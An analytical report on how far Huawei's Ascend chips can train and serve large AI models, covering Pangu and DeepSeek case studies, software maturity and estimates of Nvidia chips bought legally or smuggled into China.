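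The model is far too big for one chip, so Huawei split the large matrices in each layer across the eight chips of a server and divided the layers among 16 pipeline stages, which process the text in turn. Within each stage, 32 chips share the 256 experts of every layer, eight per chip. Stages sit idle while the pipeline fills and empties, which would have wasted about 19% of the time. Giving each stage two shorter stretches of layers instead of one long one cut this to about 10%.

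Each token also has to reach the chips that hold its eight chosen experts, and many of those are in other servers, where the links are much slower. Huawei handles this in three steps:

1. Each chip exchanges its tokens with the chips in the same position in the other servers.
2. Each server picks out the tokens that its own experts need and distributes them over its fast internal links.
3. While these messages travel, the chips calculate on a different small batch of text, so they rarely have to wait.

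Huawei says that calculation hides 95% of the communication in this way.

Memory was the next constraint. During training, a chip has to store each layer's intermediate results until they have been used to calculate changes to the model's weights. The standard way to save memory is to discard the results of whole layers and recalculate them later, which means repeating a lot of computation. Huawei discarded only results that took up a lot of memory but were quick to recalculate. It moved some of the others to the server's ordinary memory and fetched them back just before the chip needed them.

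Popular experts cause delays too, because the other chips must wait for the chip with the most tokens. Many developers cap the number of tokens per expert and drop the rest. At this model's size, a typical cap would have dropped about 8% of tokens, and dropping tokens made the model learn less well in small-scale tests. Huawei instead forecasts which experts will be busy and moves them between chips during training, which raised utilisation by a tenth.

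Huawei gives the relative gain from each of its main groups of changes. Applied to its starting point, they imply the following path:

| Change | Utilisation after the change |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 18.9% |
| Selective recalculation and use of ordinary memory | 21.9% |
| Communication hidden behind calculation | 24.3% |
| Faster instructions from the server's main processors | 28.2% |
| Small routines merged into larger ones | 30.0% |

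The main processors had not been issuing instructions fast enough to keep the Ascend chips busy. Fixing this with better software, without changing the chips, produced the largest gain.

### What 30% utilisation means

The formula for model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is

MFU = (operations per token × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip)

At 30% utilization, a cluster loses the other 70% of its theoretical capacity to waiting, recalculation and other overheads. No large run gets close to 100%. Meta reported 43% for its dense Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 Nvidia H100s, and 41% on 16,384. Huawei reports 52% for Pangu Ultra, also a dense model, on 8,192 Ascends.

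The Ascend's higher MFU doesn't make it the better training chip, because MFU is a share of each chip's own peak, and a slower chip needs less data per second to stay busy. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another Huawei paper, puts the 910B's peak at 376 to 400 TFLOPS at 16 bits, depending on the version, while the H100 reaches 989. Multiplying each chip's peak by its utilisation rate gives about 200 TFLOPS of useful work per Ascend and 425 per H100.

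For Pangu Ultra MoE, the best comparison is DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model of similar size that uses 37 billion parameters per token. DeepSeek trained it on H800s, the version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, and reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. Huawei's figures for Pangu give about 240 tokens per second per chip. Adjusted for the slightly larger number of parameters Pangu uses per token, the training throughput of 6,000 Ascends was therefore equal to that of about 1,000 H800s.

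The H800's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of about 2.5 in the roughly sixfold difference. DeepSeek also did much of the work in 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the 910B doesn't support. The rest of the difference probably comes from memory, networking and software.

Huawei's 30% utilization figure may also overstate the chips' performance. The rule of six operations per active parameter per token gives only about 15% for the same run, against 35% for DeepSeek-V3. Huawei may be counting attention arithmetic, which the rule leaves out, or using a slower version of the 910B as its reference. Tokens per second are easier to compare because they don't depend on these choices.

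### CANN

People who write model code for Nvidia's chips rarely program the chips directly. Their code calls ready-made routines (operators) for steps such as multiplying two matrices, and Nvidia's CUDA libraries have a fast version of almost every operator they need. Huawei's CANN software does the same job for Ascend chips. In Chen and colleagues' part-by-part comparison, both have a driver, a library of operators, a library for messages between chips, and a language for writing new operators. They write that CANN's core functions work, but that it lacks many of the rarer operators, outside tools, and the large community that keeps CUDA software up to date.

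A missing operator slows the chip down because the program has to build the step from several smaller operators, each of which writes its result to memory for the next one to read back. The arithmetic units are mostly idle during these transfers. A single merged operator can keep the data on the chip, which is why merging routines raised Pangu Ultra MoE's utilisation. Some existing operators are also slow. Convolutions, a common step in image processing, ran so inefficiently that Chen and colleagues rewrote them as matrix multiplications.

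Common training software for Nvidia chips can't run unchanged on Ascend chips, so Huawei maintains adapted versions. These seem to calculate correctly. When Chen and colleagues trained models on the same data with Huawei's software and with a tool used on Nvidia chips, the models scored within 1.5 points of each other.

Some of the work of porting CUDA code to Ascend chips is now routine. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), an October paper about a model that reads and generates images, describes an add-on that redirects CUDA calls to the Ascend, so the developers didn't have to rewrite them. They still had to rebuild part of the attention code and the code that runs the experts, because the originals depended on software for Nvidia-style chips.

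### A field study of running models on Ascend

*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, July 2026) is a rare detailed account of using Ascend chips by someone outside Huawei. It covers running trained models, not training them. Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong in Shenzhen, set up two services on one machine with 16 Ascend 910s. One used a compressed DeepSeek model of about 300 GB to grade the answers of twenty other language models, and the other ran a 540 GB model that answers questions about images.

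Both eventually worked, and the image model scored as well as it did in its original software. But Yu had to make twelve changes to the Ascend version of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and turn off several features meant to increase speed. One bug corrupted the image model's calculations without any error message. Others appeared only when real requests arrived, even though start-up had looked normal. The chips sometimes failed under sustained load, with error codes too obscure to identify the cause, so Yu ran a separate program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary.

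The grading service also slowed under load. Its total output peaked at about four simultaneous streams of requests. At six, each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed.

Yu chose models that use some of the newest and least-tested parts of the software. He notes that simpler models would cause less trouble and that later releases will probably fix several of the bugs. The study covers one machine and one version of vLLM, with no controlled benchmark against Nvidia, so it can't show how much slower Ascend chips are. Yu concludes that engineering time costs more than the hardware.

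The findings apply only partly to training. Pretraining doesn't use vLLM, but it uses CANN's operators, which Yu suspects cause the chip failures. Reinforcement learning also needs a serving program, such as vLLM, to generate the model's answers. Huawei can assign the people who wrote CANN to such problems, while other developers depend on Huawei's support.

### Other models trained on Chinese chips

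Claims of training on Chinese chips often cover only the later stages. In *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, James (2026) reports one such case, which used about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. In *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*, Feng (2026) writes that Chinese chipmakers have succeeded in inference but still struggle with training.

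Training described as "end to end" on Ascend chips doesn't always include pretraining the language model. Chen and colleagues use the phrase for MindVL, a Huawei model that handles images and text, but they started from the published weights of Alibaba's Qwen3 or of DeepSeek-V3. They then trained the larger version on Ascend chips with about 100 billion tokens, less than 1% of the number used for Pangu Ultra.

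Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, lists five models trained on Chinese chips by June 2026, and describes the country's labs as still experimenting with moving the earlier phases of training onto them. The developers of the following models say they did the whole of the training on Huawei hardware:

- Z.ai, one of China's leading model developers, trained the image generator GLM-Image on servers with Ascend chips, according to ZDNet Korea's *"엔비디아 없어도 된다"…中 지푸AI, 화웨이 칩만으로 '두뇌' 만들었다* (2026).
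- China Telecom trained its TeleChat3 models on Ascend 910Bs with 15 trillion tokens. The largest has 105 billion parameters and uses 4.7 billion per token. RCR Wireless' *China Telecom built its own AI models with home-grown hardware* (2026) notes that the company shared nothing about efficiency or failure rates.
- China Telecom followed in November 2026 with Xing4.1-Preview, which has 285 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion per token. Faisal (2026), in *China Telecom Open-Sources a 285B AI Model Trained Entirely on Huawei Chips*, gives the cluster as 8,192 Ascend 910Cs. Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026) adds that researchers redesigned the model's architecture to suit the chip, as Huawei had done for Pangu.

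The most ambitious claim comes from Meituan, a food-delivery company. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that Meituan trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter model on more than 35 trillion tokens, using over 50,000 Chinese-made chips. LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The analyst Paul Triolo told Fortune (2026) that training such a model on domestic hardware would have been "inconceivable" when the US controls began in October 2022.

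It is less clear which chips Meituan used. *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 Was Trained Entirely on Chinese Chips* (Park, 2026) identifies them as Huawei Ascends. But according to *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* (xyzlabs), the document Meituan published with the model mentions only "AI ASIC superpods" (an ASIC is a chip designed for one kind of task). Meituan also reports in the document that the run never had to go back to an earlier saved state. Meituan is the only source for this claim, but if it is right, large domestic clusters have become fairly reliable.

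If the chips were Ascend 910Bs or 910Cs, 50,000 of them would equal roughly 20,000 to 40,000 H100e, several times the Pangu clusters. The run may not have been much larger than Pangu Ultra's. If the model uses 40 to 60 billion parameters per token, an assumption based on similar models, training it on 35 trillion tokens would take 0.8 to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By Huawei's calculation, Pangu Ultra took 29% of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. The compute used in frontier runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 is probably only a few percent of the largest.

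Outsiders can test a model's published weights but can't tell from them which chips it was trained on. Developers also have reasons to exaggerate. Z.ai's shares rose by more than 80% just after the company announced its cooperation with Huawei, according to ZDNet Korea. The two Pangu papers are more convincing than a press release because they include failed options, intermediate utilisation rates and enough numbers to check some of the claims.

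### The allegation about Pangu Pro

In July 2025 an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub alleging that Huawei had derived Pangu Pro MoE, a smaller model in the Pangu family, from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. The analysis found a correlation of 0.927 between patterns in the two models' attention weights, according to zhangxinyue (2025), writing for TMTPost. It also cited an Alibaba copyright notice left in Huawei's published code.

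Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes the lab as saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder found an archived copy.

The copyright notice suggests that Huawei reused some of Alibaba's code, which open-source licences generally allow, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused the weights. The correlation is stronger evidence of that, though how strong depends on how often independently trained models match as closely, and an anonymous analysis is a weak basis for judging that. If the allegation were true, Pangu Pro would no longer be evidence of pretraining from scratch on Ascends, and Huawei's other claims would deserve more suspicion. The allegation doesn't concern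 Pangu Ultra or Pangu Ultra MoE, which are both many times larger than the Qwen model in question.

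## DeepSeek: a leading developer between Nvidia and Huawei

Huawei had strong reasons to make its Pangu runs succeed, and it could design the models around its own chip. The experience of DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers of open-weight models, is a better test of how useful Ascend chips are to a company that doesn't make them. DeepSeek has used both Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, mostly for different jobs.

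### V3, R2 and the return to Nvidia

DeepSeek trained V3, its main model of December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 54 days at the speed DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek then built R1 on V3.

DeepSeek tried Ascend chips for R2, the successor to R1. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed sources, that the company had failed to complete a training run on them. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia for training and kept the Ascend chips for inference.

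Huawei published its two Pangu papers the same year, so the chips could evidently train a large model. But Huawei had fitted those models to its own chips, while DeepSeek had developed its models and software on Nvidia's hardware. That difference probably explains some of the failure, though the reports are not detailed enough to show how much.

### V4 and its communication scheme

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes. Press figures for them vary, but the company's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives the following:

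| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 33 trillion | 32 trillion |

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best closed models by three to six months in reasoning. With a million tokens of context, it uses 10% as much KV cache memory as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, and 27% as much arithmetic per token. These savings help on any chip but matter more to a company short of HBM.

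The technical report mentions Ascend chips when describing a scheme that, like Huawei's for Pangu, overlaps communication between experts with computation. DeepSeek divides the experts into small groups, or waves. While a chip computes one wave, it receives the tokens for the next and sends back the results of the previous one. DeepSeek tested the scheme on both Nvidia and Ascend chips and reports speedups of 1.5 to 1.73 times for ordinary inference, and up to 1.96 times for jobs such as generating answers during reinforcement learning.

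DeepSeek also gives a condition for hiding all of V4-Pro's expert traffic behind calculation:

peak operations per second ÷ link bandwidth in bytes per second ≤ 6,144

Huawei's 950DT performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and can send 1 terabyte per second, a ratio of 1,000 operations per byte, which is about a sixth of the limit. If the Atlas 950's layered network cut the bandwidth to a quarter, the ratio would rise to 4,000, still within the limit. The limit ignores delays and uneven loads, but the comparison suggests that the layered network is less of a handicap for this kind of model than its design implies.

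A successful test of one communication scheme doesn't show which chips pretrained the model, but some of the technical report's wording points to Nvidia. DeepSeek describes its code for the backward pass, a calculation used only in training, in terms of "SMs", Nvidia's name for the blocks of arithmetic units on its chips. It also checked new routines against hand-written CUDA versions. This is good evidence that DeepSeek developed its training code on Nvidia chips, but weaker evidence that it ran the final training on them.

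### The dispute over V4's training

"Trained on Ascend" could mean several things that require very different amounts of work. Running V4-Pro takes the least hardware. At 4 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 0.8 terabytes and would fit in the memory of six 950DTs. Post-training changes the weights, so the cluster also has to store a higher-precision copy of each parameter and two running averages for it. With a common training method, these take up about 19 terabytes. Pretraining needs the same storage, and a large cluster has to keep running long enough to process 33 trillion tokens.

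Four claims about V4 are in circulation:

| Source | Claim | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | It tested its communication scheme on Nvidia and Ascend chips | Which chips pretrained the models |
| Huawei | Its chips did part of the training of V4-Flash | Which part, and on how many chips |
| A US official | DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's most advanced chips | Whether Ascends did any of the work |
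| Some press reports | DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascends | Which model and which stage |

The press reports conflict with the US official's claim if both are about pretraining. Huawei's claim is compatible with either. For example, DeepSeek could have pretrained both models on Nvidia chips and used Ascends for some of V4-Flash's post-training.

Huawei's claim is also the best reason to doubt the press reports. If Ascends had pretrained V4-Pro, Huawei would have had a strong reason to announce it, yet it claimed only part of the training of the smaller model. A Russian-language report from November, *Следующее поколение DeepSeek будут обучать на китайских ускорителях Huawei Ascend* (2026), also supports this doubt. It says that Chinese chips have so far mainly run DeepSeek's models, and that V5 could be the company's first large model pretrained on Ascends.

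DeepSeek therefore probably did most or all of V4's pretraining on Nvidia hardware, though it is less clear which chips it used. If the US official is right, DeepSeek used chips it could not lawfully import, and would have had to rent them abroad or get them from smugglers. None of the four claims includes the number of chips or hours used for any stage, although DeepSeek published both for V3.

### Post-training V4-Pro on Ascend chips

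In June 2026, a Huawei-led team claimed to have post-trained V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs, a figure James attributes to the Shenzhen government. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical paper released in July by the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, apparently describes the same project. It explains how the institute adapted V4 to operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes.

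The institute started from DeepSeek's published weights and trained the model in two stages. Continued pretraining used specialist texts, including worked problems whose answers a solver program had checked. Fine-tuning used about 10,000 example problems with solutions. Both stages updated all the model's parameters, which is much harder than the common shortcut of training a small add-on.

Using an existing open-source recipe, V4-Pro's training reached a utilisation (MFU) of only 11.67%. The institute found several causes:

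- Communication took up just over half of the chips' working time. Most of it came from adding up partial results and passing data between pipeline stages. Messages between experts made up only 14.5% of it, which fits DeepSeek's view that fast links can make this traffic cheap.
- V4's attention looks up scattered pieces of earlier text. On the Ascend, these routines spent most of their time moving data while the arithmetic units sat largely idle.
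- The software split each training step into more than 200,000 small routines, a problem Huawei also had with Pangu.

The institute split the model's matrices across fewer chips, which reduced traffic between chips, and kept some training data in the servers' ordinary memory. It also merged many small routines and built an AI agent to rewrite the slowest ones. Merging made one common step almost nine times as fast, and the agent made the attention routines 9% to 24% faster. Together, the changes raised utilisation to 34.22%.

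V4-Pro's average score on four operations research tests rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. V4-Flash improved from 60.54% to 71.81%, about 4 points above OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini. The institute ran these tests itself, and they cover a narrow subject, but the results suggest the training worked as intended.

The paper also describes a stability test in which V4-Flash trained for 800 steps on 128 processors without a failed step. It lists 64 GB of memory per processor, half of what a 910C has, so it probably counts the chip's two dies separately, which would mean the run used 64 chips. If the Shenzhen government counted the same way, its figure of 1,000 chips would mean 500.

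None of this shows where DeepSeek pretrained V4, because anyone can download the published weights and continue training them on other hardware. The 800-step run also processed at most 840 million tokens, about 1/38,000 as many as V4-Flash's pretraining.

But each step of continued pretraining involves the same kind of calculation as pretraining from scratch. At 34% utilisation, 1,000 910Cs would take about 14 months to process V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, and 8,192 would take seven or eight weeks. Huawei has used clusters of that size for Pangu. So pretraining a model like V4-Pro on Ascends looks feasible in theory, if utilisation doesn't fall in a larger cluster and failures don't interrupt the run too often. DeepSeek reportedly got stuck at the pretraining stage with R2.

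The institute's project tested only part of what a developer needs for post-training. Neither of its two stages is reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek used in post-training V4.

### Running V4 and V4.1

Evidence that Ascends can run DeepSeek's models is much stronger. *DeepSeek-V4 Officially Released and Open-Sourced* (Zhang, 2026) reports that when V4 came out, Huawei announced that its Ascend 950 and A3 supernodes supported it. TrendForce notes that several Chinese chipmakers supported V4 on the day of release, whereas support for chips other than Nvidia's had typically come months later.

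Launch-day support doesn't guarantee good performance. SemiAnalysis found that even TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's own software for serving models, did not work well with V4 at first. Some of the work of getting a new model with an unusual architecture to run on Ascends would therefore be needed on Nvidia chips too.

DeepSeek has since done much of this work itself. In late September, it released Ascend versions of several of its software libraries. Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026) reports that the two companies developed and tuned the software on a system of 128 Ascend 950s. The most important part may be support for TileLang, a programming language that DeepSeek also used for V4. A compiler translates TileLang routines for Nvidia, AMD, Apple or Huawei chips. This makes it easier to leave CUDA, although the fastest routines still need tuning for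 each chip.

*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) calls Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". This view is far more favourable than Epoch AI's and hard to reconcile with the twelve changes Yu had to make to run two models. But Yu was one researcher using general-purpose software in the summer, while Shan and Patel were looking at code that DeepSeek's engineers had written for their own models. Other developers should benefit most from that code if their models resemble DeepSeek's.

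In December, DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports. According to 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek V4.1*, the code already handles large-scale user traffic on Ascend 950DTs. With inputs averaging 98,000 tokens, users typically wait 277 milliseconds for the first token and then receive 138 tokens per second. The release omits some parts of a full service, such as load balancing.

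An Italian technology site compares the 950DT with Nvidia's Blackwell generation, using DeepSeek's figures. The table follows Tecnoandroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT: DeepSeek accelera l'inferenza di 2,75 volte*:

| Measure | 950DT as a share of a Blackwell-class chip |
|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | 17% |
| Memory bandwidth | 50% |
| Prefill speed | 33% |
| Decode speed | about 30% |
| Revenue per hour | about 37% |

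The decode figure is lower than the 950DT's memory bandwidth would suggest, and the prefill figure is better than its arithmetic speed would, so peak specifications are evidently only a rough guide to performance. DeepSeek also used software changes to raise decode speed from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens per second per chip, partly by spreading the experts over 64 chips instead of 32. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, used to estimate that one Blackwell was worth four Ascends. Judging by the new figures, it is worth about three.

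DeepSeek estimates that each 950DT brings in about 118 yuan of revenue an hour. At that rate, a chip costing 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about three months of continuous use, not counting electricity, servers and staff. This helps explain why DeepSeek wants more Ascends even though each does only about a third of the work of a Blackwell.

If the Blackwell figures come from DeepSeek's own service, the company also has access to chips that Nvidia can't legally sell in China. That would fit the US official's claim about V4, but DeepSeek could be renting the chips, and access for inference in late 2026 doesn't show what it used for training months earlier.

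### The Inner Mongolia data centre and the next models

DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Neither DeepSeek nor Huawei had confirmed the plan when Hardwareluxx's *Huawei Ascend 950DT: DeepSeek plant KI-Cluster im Gigawatt-Maßstab* covered it.

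Those chips would have the peak arithmetic throughput of about 81,000 H100s but the memory bandwidth of about 190,000, so they would be better suited to running models than to training them. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek Bets On 160,000 Huawei Chips To Power AI Push*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says that DeepSeek intends to use them mainly for inference and does not currently plan to train models on them. At the quoted price of about $37,000 each, the chips alone would cost around $6 billion.

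Huawei can't fill DeepSeek's order for 950DT chips quickly, and may need more than a year. Outlook Business puts 950DT output in 2026 in the low hundreds of thousands, and Huawei has other customers to supply. DeepSeek's order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 production and is larger than the 100,000 chips that Huawei reportedly aimed to make.

CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) reports that a shortage of high-end compute limits how many requests DeepSeek's V4-Pro can handle, and that the company expects to cut the model's price sharply once Ascend 950 systems arrive in volume.

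Liang's own training plans sound more ambitious than what Bloomberg reported. He told investors that training on Huawei's and other domestic chips was one of DeepSeek's biggest strategic bets and had to succeed, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek to use more domestic chips like Huawei for AI training*, which relays a report by The Information. He expected deliveries between the fourth quarter of 2026 and the first quarter of 2027. Both reports could be right if the Inner Mongolia chips are for inference and DeepSeek trains on other chips, or if it starts training on Ascends later.

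Liang also said that DeepSeek was training a model with 2 trillion parameters, which observers took to be V4.1 Pro, and planned one with 8 trillion. Chinese media calculated that the smaller model would need 30,000 H100s, 60,000 Ascend 910Cs or 30,000 Ascend 950s. The Ascend 950 figure looks too low, since a 950 has about half the peak 8-bit speed of an H100. Reports about V4.1 Flash cover the chips that run it but not the ones that trained it.

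The November report that DeepSeek will pretrain V5 on Ascend 950s is unconfirmed. A successful run would be much stronger evidence that Ascend chips are suitable for training than anything DeepSeek has done with them so far. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. Much depends on how fast Huawei can deliver chips, because until supply improves, any 950DT that DeepSeek uses to train V5 can't be used to serve customers.

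## Nvidia chips inside China: old stock, smuggling and the H200 licences

Huawei sells into a market that already has a large stock of Nvidia hardware. Chinese companies bought part of it legally before each tightening of US controls, and smugglers may have brought in a similar amount. In 2026, the US also licensed sales of Nvidia's H200, but China let in only a small share of the approved chips. That episode is the best evidence so far on whether Nvidia sales slow China's move to its own chips.

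### Chips bought before each ban

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts legal purchases by model, mostly from Epoch AI's sales data:

| Chip | When China could buy it | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | until October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | until October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
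| AMD MI250X and MI308X | various | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | | 1,970,000 | 460,000 |

ChinaTalk gives a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000 H100e for the total. The range is fairly narrow because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. Most of the uncertainty comes from the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide, so analysts have to guess China's share.

After BIS restricted the A800 and H800 in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, which has about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but more memory bandwidth (4 terabytes per second, against 3.35). H20s make up three quarters of the legal chips but less than half of their total computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). Their combined memory bandwidth equals that of about 1.8 million H100s, and ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably better than the H100 for inference.

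The United States began requiring a licence for H20 exports to China in April 2025 but relented in July. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip.

The research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million cards to China's AI server market in 2025 alone, according to Tom's Hardware. That is more than ChinaTalk's count for all years. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely for only the first few months of 2025, so IDC's figure probably includes many weaker cards, which would add little to the total in H100e.

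### How quickly the stock ages

Chips lose their value for frontier training before they wear out. Epoch AI puts the typical lifespan of an Nvidia AI chip at three to six years, so some of the A100s from 2020 and 2021 have probably failed already. ChinaTalk doesn't subtract failed chips. Recent generations have remained useful for frontier training for about four years on average, according to the Institute for Progress report *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025). By that measure, the A100 and A800 stopped being useful for frontier training around 2024. The H800, like the H100, belongs to the 2022 Hopper generation and is reaching the end of its four years now. Nvidia now releases roughly one new generation a year, which may shorten the period for later chips.

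The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, so a given cluster soon becomes too small for them. Developers can still use old chips for experiments, smaller models and inference.

The H800s are the only chips in the legal stock that are well suited to large training runs in 2026, and they total about 116,000 H100 equivalents. The H20s are newer, but it takes almost seven of them to match one H800's peak arithmetic speed.

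### Estimates of smuggling

Smuggled chips are mostly newer and faster, because a smuggler takes much the same risk for a good chip as for a poor one. Three organisations have estimated how many reached China:

| Estimate | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total (H100e) | 90% range for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | ~103,000 | none | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
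| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000 to 1.6 million |

(Epoch AI's yearly figures are medians, which don't add up exactly to the median of the total.)

The earliest estimate, from the Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS, 2025), was about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Epoch AI converted this to the 103,000 H100e in the table, allowing for the A100s among the chips. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy and probably unreliable.

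ChinaTalk adopted the CNAS figure, counted each chip as one H100e, and ran its own simulation for 2025. It raised its median estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after US prosecutors announced a large case against employees of the server maker Supermicro.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) approaches the same quantity from both ends of the trade. On the export side, it adds up allegations from indictments and the press, discounts them for errors and for chips that never arrived, and divides by the share of smuggling that it thinks becomes public:

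smuggled chips = publicly alleged chips that arrived ÷ detection rate

Epoch AI's median estimate of the smuggling detection rate is 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%, based partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the chips in known cases amounted to 130,000 H100 equivalents, the total smuggled would be about 520,000 at the median rate, 1.3 million at 10% and 160,000 at 80%. The range can't get much narrower because nobody knows the true detection rate.

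Epoch AI's estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. It follows CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The median result is 700,000 H100 equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the export side. The combined estimate of about 660,000 would be roughly a third of all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

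The three sources agree, but they aren't fully independent, because ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both build on CNAS. Trade statistics are a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of dollars to compute that Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e. Ordinary errors in customs records could explain some of the gap. But if most of it is smuggling, this route alone accounts for more than half of the low end of Epoch AI's range.

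At the median estimates, legal and smuggled chips together came to roughly 0.9 to 1.1 million H100e of foreign hardware inside China at the end of 2025. Some of it is less useful than the rest. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk says it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them. Many of the chips are also scattered among small buyers. In 2024, a vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, which is far too few for a large training run.

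### The US prosecutions

The cases in Epoch AI's list add up to about 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for nearly 90% of that. In the larger one, the Department of Justice indicted several Supermicro employees, accusing them of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through another company. Epoch AI estimates that this amounts to about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025 and, more generally, that most of the other company's orders ended up there.

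The other large entry, about 111,000 H100e, covers chips that seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. It is based on press reports and import records, and Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none went to China.

The remaining US cases are small by comparison. Hao Global reached a plea deal over 1,776 H100s, which the document says are believed to have reached China. The ALX Solutions case involves about 1,600 H100 equivalents, and the Janford Realtor case involves 400 A100s. US officials also stopped two shipments that included ten supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s, according to a statement that Khan and colleagues cite. As of April 2026, prosecutors had not proved in court most of the allegations in Epoch AI's list.

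These cases may have disrupted the trade somewhat. In late October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Rising demand could also explain the increase.

The asking price suggests how much buyers prefer Nvidia. It works out to about 750,000 yuan per H200, while Huawei was quoting about 250,000 yuan for a 950DT, which has half the H200's peak arithmetic speed. The H200 therefore costs about 50% more per unit of peak speed. Part of the difference pays for the rest of the server, and an asking price isn't a sale, but sellers could hardly ask so much if buyers considered the chips interchangeable.

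Some Chinese developers also seem to have trained models on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are banned in China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes research that found numerical patterns suggesting this in the weights of leading Chinese open models. Researchers can't tell from the patterns whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented them abroad.

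### The H200 licences

The H200 has the same logic die as the H100, so it counts as one H100e, though its memory is larger and faster. It is almost seven times as fast as the H20 in 8-bit calculations. Its total processing performance is nearly ten times the level at which US controls begin.

The Trump administration announced on 8 December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. BIS published the rule on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

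- A company could send China and Macau at most half as many chips as it supplied for use inside the United States.
- Sales could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Buyers had to follow compliance procedures, including screening requirements.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.

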